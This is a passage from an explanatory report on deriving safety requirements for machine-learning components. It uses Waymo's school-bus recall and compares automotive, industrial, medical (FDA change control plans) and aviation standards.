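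Ratiu and colleagues note that published lists contain many indicators but often don't explain why each one contributes to safety. They propose a standard form of argument that states the reason, and "meta-SPIs" that monitor whether the indicators work as expected. A meta-SPI for the school-bus example could compare the passings that the company's software flags with those that cameras on the buses record. If the cameras record 20 and the software flags 12, the indicator is missing at least eight.

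### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's problems with school buses are a public example of this process. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, then drove around it near children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation. The regulator thought similar incidents had probably already happened because the fleet drove so many miles.

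Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because its software classified it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

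| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The August release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring records what the company later identifies as the first known case |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a fix outside its normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | All affected cars receive the fix |
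| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |

After the fix, the cars no longer prioritised clearing the way over staying still for a school bus. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last on 14 November, and reported no collisions.

Other counts were higher. By early December, the Austin school district had recorded 20 incidents and Atlanta's schools six, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Some of these 26 incidents may have had other causes, and others may never have led to a citation. Austin's 20th citation came after the fix had reached every car. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gives counts of 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January.

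The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating within its boundaries during the hours when children get on and off school buses, and said the company refused. Waymo pointed to its overall record, which it said included twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That is a serious argument against withdrawing the whole service, but it doesn't show that the cars were safe around school buses. Waymo restricted its operations for floods and construction zones the following year, so it could have restricted them during school bus hours too.

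One of the later incidents appears to have had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but its account suggests that the car's safe behaviour depended on an assumption that the assistant would answer correctly.

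In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. It said most of the incidents had occurred after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The fix therefore did not end the problem, but it may have reduced the rate of incidents. The fault had existed for about two months before the fix was complete, and almost a year had passed since, so most incidents could fall after the fix even if the rate had dropped.

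Calculating how often Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses requires knowing how many they meet. NHTSA requested that number in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), but Waymo has publicly mentioned only "thousands" of school bus encounters a week. The company says it has received no citations since March 2026. If its cars met 2,000 stopped buses a week over 20 school weeks and never passed one, the rule of three would put the rate below about 1 in 13,000. But a car is cited only if someone records and reports it, so the lack of citations doesn't establish that Waymo's cars passed no buses.

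### Missing, or known and not met?

The requirement to stop for a school bus was certainly known, since all 50 US states have it in law and Waymo's cars usually slowed or stopped before driving on. At the level of the whole vehicle, R was complete on this point, but the cars failed to meet it.

At a more detailed level, a requirement may have been missing. The requirements to stay stopped for a bus and not to block a bus are both reasonable, but they clash when a stopped car's software calculates that the car is in the way. Engineers needed a rule for that boundary condition, and the fix supplied one by giving priority to staying stopped. Waymo's report does not state whether the company had already written down such a rule. If it had, the August release violated a known requirement, and the remedy was better regression tests. If it hadn't, the requirement was missing, and the company also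 needed to search for other clashes involving the same feature.

The second explanation fits the published account better. The feature had existed before August without causing this behaviour, so nobody testing the old software would have had a reason to write the rule. The change in prediction then made the boundary condition common. A clash between requirements, an interaction between two parts of the software and a change after deployment all contributed to the gap in the requirements.

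The January incident points to another missing requirement. A car that has correctly stopped for a bus needs a rule for what to do when a remote assistant wrongly tells it that the signals are off. A rule that ranks staying stopped above clearing the way does not cover this case, because the car has been told it has no reason to stay stopped. One possible rule is that the assistant cannot override the car's detection of a stop arm. This would prevent a repeat if the car can detect the arm reliably, but a false detection could leave it stuck behind a parked bus with no one able to release it.

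## What standards for road vehicles and industrial systems ask for

Most safety standards prescribe a process for finding hazards, deriving requirements from them, checking those requirements and keeping the evidence. They do this because the committees that write them can't foresee specific failures any better than developers can. No standard has a rule, for example, for a remote assistant who misreads a school bus's signals.

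Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, explains that standards contain normative clauses, which anyone claiming to follow the standard must fulfil, and informative clauses, which only give guidance. Standards from ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. But courts treat both kinds of clause as a guide to good practice, and Nolte and colleagues point out that product laws typically demand development in line with the state of the art. A carmaker that ignores a voluntary standard may therefore have to justify that decision after a crash.

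### ISO 26262 and the missing specification

ISO 26262 is the main standard for functional safety in road vehicles, or protection against hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics and software. ISO published it in 2011 and revised it in 2018. Engineers start from hazards of the whole vehicle, set a safety goal for each and refine the goals into requirements for hardware and software. Each requirement inherits a risk grade from A to D, called an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), and higher grades require more rigorous methods.

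The standard requires the set of safety requirements to be complete, with no requirement contradicting another. It also requires engineers to analyse the effects of a change before they make it. These rules are hard to apply to a component whose behaviour nobody can write down.

In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) checked whether each requirement in the software part of the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 still works for learned components. They found that the standard assumes engineers can specify a component completely and verify each level of design against the one above. A pedestrian detector has no complete specification, and they argue that a training set is no substitute for one.

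They also estimated how much of the standard stops working. It lists 83 software methods, such as inspections and unit tests, and recommends or highly recommends them depending on the ASIL. Salay and Czarnecki gave a recommended method a weight of 1 and a highly recommended one a weight of 2. They then calculated

usable share = weight of the methods that still apply / weight of all methods

separately for verification and testing, and averaged the results over the four ASILs.

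| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can follow how the component works | 50% | 52% |
| A specification exists, but people cannot follow how the component works | 26% | 97% |

A neural network that detects pedestrians has both problems, so only methods that work despite both can be used on it. These make up at most 26 per cent of the verification methods and 52 per cent of the testing methods, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends each one. The weights don't measure how many faults a method finds, so the figures don't show how much protection is lost.

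Salay and Czarnecki's first remedy is to avoid machine learning where possible and program any requirement that engineers can specify completely. They can't do this for "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but they can for "detect obstacles within 10 metres", because radar and lidar can find obstacles without recognising them. A car that brakes for every obstacle also brakes for every pedestrian. But it brakes for drifting bags too, so the stronger requirement still trades missed people against false alarms. Salay and Czarnecki recommend it only where the resulting behaviour is acceptable. They note that it is not enough when a car must hit one of two obstacles and has to identify which is a person.

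Where machine learning is unavoidable, one proposal is to change the standard's demand for a full specification. Developers would instead write the strongest partial specification they can, set requirements for the data, and check that the two together adequately cover the component's possible inputs.

### What a partial specification can rule out

A complete specification for a detector that answers yes or no for each image allows exactly one answer for every permitted image. A partial specification may leave some answers open, and Salay and Czarnecki describe several forms it can take.

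| Form | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient condition | If I meets the condition, F(I) = yes | The object stands upright and has a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, properly connected |
| Necessary condition | If F(I) = yes, I meets the condition | The object is less than 8 feet tall |
| Invariant | F(g(I)) = F(I) | g moves the contents of the image one pixel to the right |

An invariant is easy to test, because engineers can compare the answers before and after the change without knowing which is right. But a detector that never reports anyone satisfies every invariant and every necessary condition. Only the sufficient condition rules it out, and that condition is the hardest to check, since "head" and "torso" are as difficult to define in pixels as "pedestrian". A detector could also satisfy all three rules in the table and miss every wheelchair user, so the data requirements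 have to cover such cases.

### ISO 21448 and unlisted scenarios

The Uber car in Tempe reported no fault, so a standard about malfunctions would not have been enough to prevent the crash. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when the system works as built. They can come from performance insufficiencies, such as a camera with too short a range, or from specification insufficiencies, where the specification is wrong or incomplete. The standard thus treats a missing requirement as a cause of hazards in its own right. A triggering condition, in the standard's terms, is the set of circumstances that turns an insufficiency into hazardous behaviour.

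Nolte and colleagues give the example of a car passing a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The specification insufficiency is the omission of hidden areas that may contain people, and the triggering condition is a person in such an area. They derive new requirements from this: the car's model of its surroundings must include hidden areas, the car must respond to people who may be there, and the training data must contain labelled hidden areas.

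The example still needs a limit on speed. Suppose a person could step out 10 metres ahead. With half a second before braking starts and deceleration of 7 m/s², a car travelling at v metres per second stops in time if

0.5v + v²/14 ≤ 10

which gives a top speed of 8.8 m/s, or about 32 km/h. On a road where traffic moves at 50 km/h, that limit clashes with keeping up with the traffic. A developer who only added labels to the training data would not discover this.

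ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios that a vehicle may meet into four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developer | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown to the developer | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers shrink area 2 by improving the design or restricting its use. They shrink area 3 by searching for new scenarios through analysis, simulation and road tests. They then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Nobody can measure area 3 directly, so these arguments rely on indirect evidence, such as the distance driven without a harmful event.

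A software update can also move a scenario from one area to another. If Waymo's cars handled stopped school buses correctly before August 2025, these encounters were in area 1, and the new release moved some of them to area 3 although nothing on the road had changed. ISO 21448 requires developers to keep watching for hazards after release, so they may notice such a move, but usually only after the new behaviour has appeared.

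### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to learned components. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. By June 2026, ISO had listed it as due for revision, so developers who adopt it now can expect parts of it to change.

Clause 9 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers how to derive safety requirements for AI. Richard Hawkins of the University of York wrote a worked example for the British Standards Institution (BSI), *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. According to Hawkins (2025), one objective of the clause is a "complete and consistent set of AI safety requirements" that is sufficient to ensure safety.

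- Trace each refined requirement to a requirement from the vehicle, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of an insufficiency.
- Justify that the refined requirements are reasonable for achieving the vehicle's requirements or for preventing or mitigating insufficiencies.
- Report to the vehicle's developers if the AI system does not fully meet its requirements or meets them for only part of its possible inputs.
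- Identify requirements that support safety measures during operation.

Tracing shows why each requirement is on the list but not whether one is missing. The matrix in Adelard's templates has the same weakness. The duty to report is more useful for finding emergent requirements. When a detector fails in thick fog, for example, the vehicle's developers have to decide what the car should do in those conditions.

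ISO/PAS 8800 requires each project to build its own safety argument. ISO explains that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for a committee to write detailed requirements for acceptable risk. Hazard analysis is outside the specification's scope because ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 already cover it at vehicle level. Nolte and colleagues object that the specification takes the vehicle's requirements as given and offers no method for connecting them to the analysis of the learned component. An informative annex contains an example of System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for unsafe interactions, but developers don't have to use it.

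The boundary between the documents can also divide a single problem. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to models that human knowledge does not completely define, so it covers a neural network but not a planner made only of hand-written rules. The number of missed frames that a car can tolerate depends on both the network and the planner. Two teams could each follow the right document and still leave out the limit on missed frames that connects their work.

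ISO/PAS 8800 covers several activities for managing change after release: collecting field data, periodically re-evaluating the safety argument, and retraining, revalidating and reapproving the model. It gives less guidance on models that learn while in use. Nolte and colleagues note that the specification allows for "other requirements" when developers retrain models with online methods.

### One stop sign, from vehicle to data

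Hawkins traces a requirement to recognise stop signs through these steps. The requirement starts as a maximum number of missed signs per 1,000 miles of driving.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| AI system, SR1 | Detect stop signs on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames in which a sign is within 80 metres |
| AI system, SR2 | Do not report stop signs that do not exist |
| AI system, SR3 | Place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |
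| Model, MLR1 | Achieve a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs |
| Model, MLR2 | Maintain that figure across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign |
| Data, DR1 to DR5 | Use images that are relevant, accurately labelled and balanced, and that cover each viable combination of those conditions |

Meeting SR1 does not guarantee that the car stays within the limit per 1,000 miles, because SR1 sets only an average over frames. Hawkins explains that engineers should work out how many detections the car needs for each sign. Like the earlier requirement for 95 per cent average detection of pedestrians, SR1 also needs a limit on how many frames in a row the detector may miss.

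The word order in SR2 obscures its meaning. Hawkins writes that the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame" where none exists. Read literally, this would allow false detections in up to 99 per cent of frames. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) makes the intended meaning clearer by limiting false detections to less than 1 per cent of frames. If the camera supplies ten frames a second, that still allows nearly 360 false detections an hour, so the software that decides when to brake needs its own requirement to filter them out.

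The next step combines SR1, SR2 and SR3 into one number, average precision. The detections are first ranked by confidence. As the confidence threshold falls, the detector finds more signs but usually makes more false detections. Precision is then averaged over every level of recall from 0 to 1, counting as zero at any level the detector never reaches. Mean average precision averages this figure over several classes of object, but MLR1 concerns only stop signs.

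Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of the signs covered by SR1 and reports no false ones. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.90 and counts as zero after that, so its average precision is 0.90. This meets MLR1, but the detector misses twice as many signs as SR1 allows. Raising the limit to 0.95 would exclude this detector but would not settle the conflict between limiting misses and limiting false detections, because average precision covers all thresholds and the car has to operate at a single threshold.

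Hawkins recognises that the developer must justify the figure of 0.90, but the example doesn't include the justification. Paterson and colleagues use the same figure for the same stop sign, although they warn that a single value can rarely define safe performance.

The check on position has a different flaw. The model's score depends on how much the box it draws overlaps the correct one, while SR3 sets a limit in metres. Hawkins asks the developer to show that a box that breaches the model's requirement also breaches SR3. That would show that the model's requirement is not needlessly strict. To ensure that SR3 is met, the developer has to show the reverse, that every position error above 1.2 metres makes the box count as wrong.

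A common rule accepts a box if its overlap with the correct box is at least half of their combined area. A box drawn inside the correct one with half its area would pass, even though its sides would be 71 per cent of the correct length. If the car judged distance only from the size of the box, a sign 80 metres away would appear 113 metres away. Other sensors or a map could correct this, but then the requirement applies to them as well.

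### From the model to its images

The conditions in MLR2 comprise four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage. That makes

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations

The dataset in the example has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of German traffic sign. Covering every combination once for each class would take 74,304 images. Some combinations can't occur, but even if only half could, the dataset would average about 1.4 images of each. Hawkins reports a shortage of images with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones to fill it. The example does not give the number of images for each combination.

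DR4 requires an equal number of samples for each sign in the UK's traffic sign regulations. The German dataset has only 43 classes, some of which are not used in the UK. Developers can remove the irrelevant signs, as Hawkins does, but they can't balance the data for British signs missing from the dataset. Hawkins also merges rare wildlife warnings into one class to restore the balance. Merging them changes the requirement, and the developer should record it as a change, even if it seems harmless when the concern is stop signs.

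Several trained models may meet both model requirements. Hawkins then selects a "Pareto optimal" one, meaning that no other model makes fewer errors of one kind without making more of the other. Usually several models qualify. One might miss fewer signs, while another stops less often for signs that aren't there. To choose between them, the developer has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false detection, and none of the written requirements specifies this.

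The fog test shows the process working better. In the example, the chosen model keeps its average precision at 0.90 or above until simulated haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale. Hawkins suggests that the developers could then renegotiate the system's requirements, for instance by limiting the level of fog in which the car operates. They could not have set that limit before the test. To apply it, engineers would need to convert 0.5 on an image-editing scale into a quantity the car can measure on the road, such as visibility in metres, and add a requirement to measure it.

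The example covers one round of work, and Hawkins expects a real project to repeat each stage many times. The numbers in the example are illustrations, not recommendations. The gaps matter because the example follows the prescribed steps, which evidently do not prevent a vehicle requirement from losing part of its meaning when engineers turn it into a requirement for the model.

### UL 4600 and the safety case

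The American safety organisation UL first published UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, in 2020. It requires the developer to present a safety case for the whole product, including its interactions with people, and to have that case independently assessed. The standard provides long lists of topics and known pitfalls for the safety case to address. The developer must cover some of them and may leave out others with a good reason. The standard doesn't prescribe a design or set a single level of acceptable risk.

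These lists help with completeness because they pass on lessons from other projects. They can't include a pitfall that no one has met yet, so the standard also relies on the safety performance indicators described earlier. When requirements clash, such as staying stopped for a school bus and clearing the way, the developer has to choose which takes priority and defend that choice in the safety case. An assessor can then question the choice, but only if the developer has noticed the clash.

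### York's guidance for learned components

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is the University of York's method for building a safety case for a learned component. It has six stages: defining the scope, writing the component's requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses "shall" for the required steps, but the whole document is guidance only.

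AMLAS starts from safety requirements for the whole system and assumes that another process has identified them correctly. If that process has missed a hazard, AMLAS can produce a sound argument for an incomplete set of requirements. Hawkins and colleagues state this assumption in the safety argument, so a reviewer can see that it needs evidence from elsewhere.

One of the method's examples assumes that pedestrians cross at or near a crossing, an assumption that failed in Tempe. When the car is 50 metres from a crossing, its detector must identify pedestrians "on or close to the crossing". On its own, this requirement would not cover the woman whom the Uber car hit, because she was crossing well away from the nearest crosswalk. The next stage turns the requirement into a rule that every box the model draws may be at most 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that holds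 the whole pedestrian. A model that draws no boxes would meet this rule. The method also requires limits on performance and robustness, and a limit on missed people would exclude such a model, but the example shows how easily engineers can lose part of a requirement when they translate it.

AMLAS handles emergent requirements through feedback between its stages. If verification reveals conditions in which the model fails, developers may have to collect more data, train another model or reconsider the requirements. Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring after deployment. Developers use online monitoring to compare the running component with its requirements, and offline monitoring to check whether the requirements are still suitable.

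They give an example from prostate cancer diagnosis. After an AI tool was deployed, the team found a hazardous condition that it had not foreseen during design. The tool correctly classified a sample as cancerous but marked too little of the tissue on its map. A test of classification alone would count that result as a success, but a doctor who relied on the map might overlook part of the cancer. The discovery led the team to re-evaluate its original hazard analysis.

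In another project, on a system that recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis, the first two stages were very difficult. Doctors, developers and safety engineers had to define unsafe treatment together before they could turn that definition into requirements for the model.

Paterson and colleagues list several questions that AMLAS leaves open, including how to define precise metrics for a learned component's safety requirements, how to justify the requirements on data, and how to monitor whether the safety requirements and the verification evidence remain valid throughout the component's life. The stop sign example suggests that the question about metrics is the most pressing. They also advise combining AMLAS with guidance on the wider system, such as ISO 21448 or SACE, York's own process for autonomous systems in complex environments. Hazards that arise between components fall under that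 wider guidance, because AMLAS covers only the learned component.

### IEC 61508 and systems that change themselves

IEC 61508 is the general functional safety standard for industrial equipment, and ISO 26262 adapts it for cars. IEC 61508 grades safety functions from 1 to 4 by safety integrity level (SIL) and lists suitable software techniques for each level. At SIL 2 and above, the 2010 edition classes dynamic reconfiguration and the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended". A developer may still use such a technique but has to give reasons and agree them with the assessor.

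In the standard, dynamic reconfiguration means moving software functions to the hardware that still works after a failure. The entry on it doesn't strictly cover a neural network that adjusts its own weights, but the same concern applies because the running system is no longer the one engineers tested. For planned changes, the standard requires engineers to assess the effect of each modification and repeat the affected safety work. This is feasible for a new release but not for a network that changes many times a minute.

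Ladkin identifies a more basic problem for learned components of any kind. The techniques in IEC 61508 depend on analysing how software works inside, and engineers can't do this for a typical trained network. They could use statistical tests instead, but specialists disagree about whether these are good enough for safety-related software. The York method and ISO/PAS 8800 rely heavily on measured performance, so an industrial assessor may reject the usual evidence for a car's detector even when an engineer accepts it.

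In January 2024, ISO and IEC published a joint technical report on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It classifies uses of AI by the task they perform, and AI technology by how far developers can use existing standards to show that it is safe. For Class I technology, the existing standards are enough. The whole report is informative, which means it contains no requirements that developers must meet. The two organisations have since worked on a technical specification, TS 22440, to add requirements.

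### Ladkin's objection from adaptive control

TR 5469 often describes AI as a model and an algorithm. The model holds knowledge, such as how to tell one kind of object from another, and the algorithm uses that knowledge to produce an output, such as a prediction. The report treats the algorithm much like an ordinary software library, which engineers can often check with existing methods, so the difficult part of the safety work is in the model.

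Ladkin argues that this picture does not fit adaptive control, one of the earliest uses of neural networks in safety-critical systems. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network in its flight controls. The system worked in a loop and was meant to let a pilot keep using the normal controls after damage to the aircraft's control surfaces.

1. Sensors measured the state of the aircraft and its surroundings.
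2. The controller compared this state with what the pilot wanted.
3. The network adjusted the controller's commands to allow for damage.
4. The commands moved the control surfaces, which changed the state of the aircraft.

In such a loop, the adaptive controller sends commands to the aircraft instead of making predictions for someone to consider, so a wrong command can directly cause an accident. It also contains the network, which makes it very different from an ordinary software library. Ladkin concludes that neither TR 5469 nor earlier standards adequately address the safety of adaptive controllers.

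Part of this argument is weaker than it looks, because Ladkin treats the difference between predictions and commands as irreconcilable, while TR 5469 gives prediction only as an example of an output. A defender of the report could also call the network's weights the model and the code that calculates commands from them the algorithm. Many trained controllers would then fit the description. Ladkin notes that the report defines neither "model" nor "algorithm", so both readings are possible.

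The objection is stronger for controllers that learn in use. The code that changes the weights during flight determines what the aircraft will do next, so engineers can't treat it as a neutral library even if every line is correct. They need limits on how far and how fast it may change the controller. Ladkin would require an adaptive controller to be accurate on all inputs within its operating envelope. If the controller keeps learning, it must meet this requirement with every set of weights it may reach, so there are far more cases to test than the flight conditions alone.

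Researchers checked such flight controls mainly by simulating many flights under varied conditions. NASA also had test pilots on board and flew over a thinly populated desert. A controller in a chemical plant has neither safeguard, so it would need stricter limits on its learning or a separate, fixed system that can shut the plant down.

### The documents compared

| Document | Completeness | Clashes | Whole-system properties | Change | Force |
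|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Requires a complete set and assumes full specifications | Bars contradictory requirements | Starts from vehicle hazards | Requires analysis before a change | Voluntary; normative clauses |
| ISO 21448 | Treats missing specifications as causes of hazards | Leaves priorities to the developer | Covers vehicle behaviour in scenarios | Requires monitoring in operation | Voluntary; normative clauses |
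| ISO/PAS 8800 | Seeks a complete set for the AI system | Seeks a consistent set | Takes vehicle requirements as given; requires reports of shortfalls | Covers field data and retraining; little on learning in use | Voluntary; provisional, with normative clauses |
| UL 4600 | Requires a safety case that addresses listed topics | Leaves priorities to the safety case | Covers the whole product and its users | Requires safety performance indicators | Voluntary; normative clauses |
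| AMLAS | Assumes correct system requirements; derives the component's | Asks developers to balance types of error | Relies on SACE or other guidance | Repeats stages and monitors deployment | Guidance only |
| IEC 61508 | Requires specified safety functions | Leaves priorities to the developer | Starts from hazards of the equipment | Requires impact analysis; discourages dynamic reconfiguration | Voluntary; normative clauses |
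| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Advises on AI in safety functions | Sets no rule | Relies on existing safety standards | Does not adequately cover adaptive control, according to Ladkin | Informative only |

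## What rules for medical devices, aircraft and machinery ask for

In medicine and aviation, a regulator usually has to approve a product before anyone can use it. Approval applies to the version the regulator examined, so a later change raises legal as well as technical questions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a significant change.

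### Planning changes before approval

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer describe future changes to a device in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write one. The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts. Brown and Szewczyk note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that the August version includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application.

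The first part of a plan, the description of modifications, lists each planned change. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A change may improve performance through retraining, let the device accept a new input such as images from another camera, or tune it for a group of patients it already covers. The manufacturer also states how often it will make changes, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

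The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The test data must stay separate from the training data. If a change fails its acceptance criteria because of something in the plan itself, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change.

Under the protocol, the manufacturer also compares each new version with both the original device and the version just before it. Suppose a device detects 90 per cent of cases and each update may lose up to 2 percentage points. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, five updates could lower detection to 80 per cent. Comparing each version with the original as well keeps detection at 88 per cent or above.

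In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. For example, one change might let a heart monitor accept signals from a noisier wrist sensor, and another might make its alarm more sensitive. Each could pass its own test, but together they could cause too many false alarms. The assessment also covers effects on the device's hardware and other software.

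Plans are optional, as officials stressed in the FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), and the guidance itself is not binding. But if a manufacturer departs from an authorised plan, the device will generally count as "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can seek to seize it or stop its sale.

### A patient monitor inside and outside its plan

The FDA gives the example of software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient's condition becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's.

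The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so the ones here are invented. The original device detects 90 per cent of unstable patients, and the margin is 2 percentage points. A retrained model causes far fewer false alarms and detects 89.5 per cent of unstable patients in the test. If the test included 1,000 unstable patients, the lower 95 per cent confidence bound on sensitivity is about 87.9 per cent. That is below the 88 per cent minimum, so the manufacturer can't release the model. With the same result on 2,000 unstable patients, the bound is about 88.4 per cent, so the manufacturer can release the model without a new application after updating the label and informing users.

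The margin also determines how many more missed patients are acceptable in return for fewer false alarms. If the new model avoids 300 false alarms for every 100 unstable patients, a margin of 2 points allows up to one more missed patient for every 150 false alarms avoided. The FDA asks how the manufacturer will ensure that better performance on one measure doesn't cause an unacceptable loss on another. It doesn't ask for this ratio, although anyone with the test results could calculate it.

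In the FDA's example of a change outside the plan, retraining doesn't change the model's sensitivity or false-alarm rate, but the model can now also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, but has to submit a new application because the plan has no method for testing predictions.

A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer doesn't follow the protocol. In another FDA example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding which answers are correct). This change needs a new application too.

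### What a plan made in advance can miss

The monitor that learned to predict instability also shows how a plan can miss an emergent requirement. Suppose the manufacturer doesn't notice the new ability, and the model passes a test that counts an alarm as correct if it sounds in the half hour before a patient becomes unstable. On the ward, a nurse responds to an alarm, finds the patient stable and silences the alarm. After this happens several times, she responds more slowly. The monitor now needs to show whether the patient is unstable or only likely to become so. The plan lacks this requirement because the need for it arose during training.

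Under the FDA's guidance, the manufacturer has some chances to catch the problem. It should say whether a change needs usability testing, how it will track performance in use, how it will respond to previously unknown risks, and when it would return to an earlier version. A usability test with nurses would probably reveal the early alarms, but only if the patients in the test deteriorated slowly enough for the difference to show.

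A second gap concerns the retraining data. The FDA's list of example questions covers bias, missing records, changes in clinical practice and much else, but not whether the device's own alarms altered the outcomes in the records. That effect is how the hospital alarm described earlier could fall silent after retraining. A manufacturer could answer every question on data and still plan to retrain the device on outcomes that its alarms had altered.

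Correcting a plan takes time because the FDA generally has to review the revised version as part of a new application. This is reasonable, since a company that could rewrite its own acceptance criteria would have no real limit on its changes. But it also gives a company that discovers a missing test a reason to keep using the old protocol until its next application.

The tests may soon include learned components. Some developers use a language model as a judge to grade another model's medical answers and choose which update to release. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on plans sets no thresholds for validating such judges. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the agency suggests benchmarking modified devices again and asks how to evaluate a supervisory agent that is itself a machine. The discussion paper does not specify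 what evidence a manufacturer needs for an update that a judge selected. *When evaluation becomes intervention* proposes an independent clinical evaluation of each such update, which seems the minimum, because a judge and the model it grades may make the same mistakes.

### How often manufacturers use plans

The FDA authorised 168 medical devices with machine learning in 2024, of which 28 (16.7 per cent) had a change control plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis found similarly low use for 2023 to 2025 and called it a "missed opportunity", according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

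The FDA finalised its guidance only in December 2024, so the 2024 figure mostly reflects applications that companies wrote while the guidance was a draft. A company that never intends to retrain its model also doesn't need a plan. Neither study shows how many companies updated a device under a plan, which would be better evidence of whether plans work.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software for diagnosing a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). The developers also kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients. These checks are stricter than comparing averages,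 but they could still miss cases within a group that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

Plans can in principle cover devices that keep learning in use. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for them. But Healthcare Dive reported that the agency had not authorised any adaptive device by November 2024. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on governing medical AI after release, finds that manufacturers still generally lock their models after authorisation. It adds that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because companies do not have to report one. A locked model could therefore lose accuracy for years without appearing in the database.

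### Learning assurance for aircraft

Developers of conventional aircraft software trace each piece of code to a requirement, but nobody can do this for the weights of a trained network. In a concept paper on AI that learns from data, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore introduced learning assurance, a planned series of checks on the data, the training and the finished model. The checks are meant to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on inputs that were not in its training data.

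Developers start with the requirements for the component and its operational design domain. They then specify and collect the data, train the model and verify it. Next, they convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because conversion can change its outputs, for example by rounding the weights. Finally, they check that the data and tests covered the original requirements.

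The operational design domain is defined for the learned component and can be narrower than the conditions in which the aircraft flies. An airliner may be allowed to land in snow even though its runway detector is not designed for snow. Someone then has to write a requirement for the pilot or another system to take over. EASA also wants the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the domain, both in their range and in their distribution. The distribution check is necessary because a low sun and a wet runway may each be within range, while the data contain no images of the two together.

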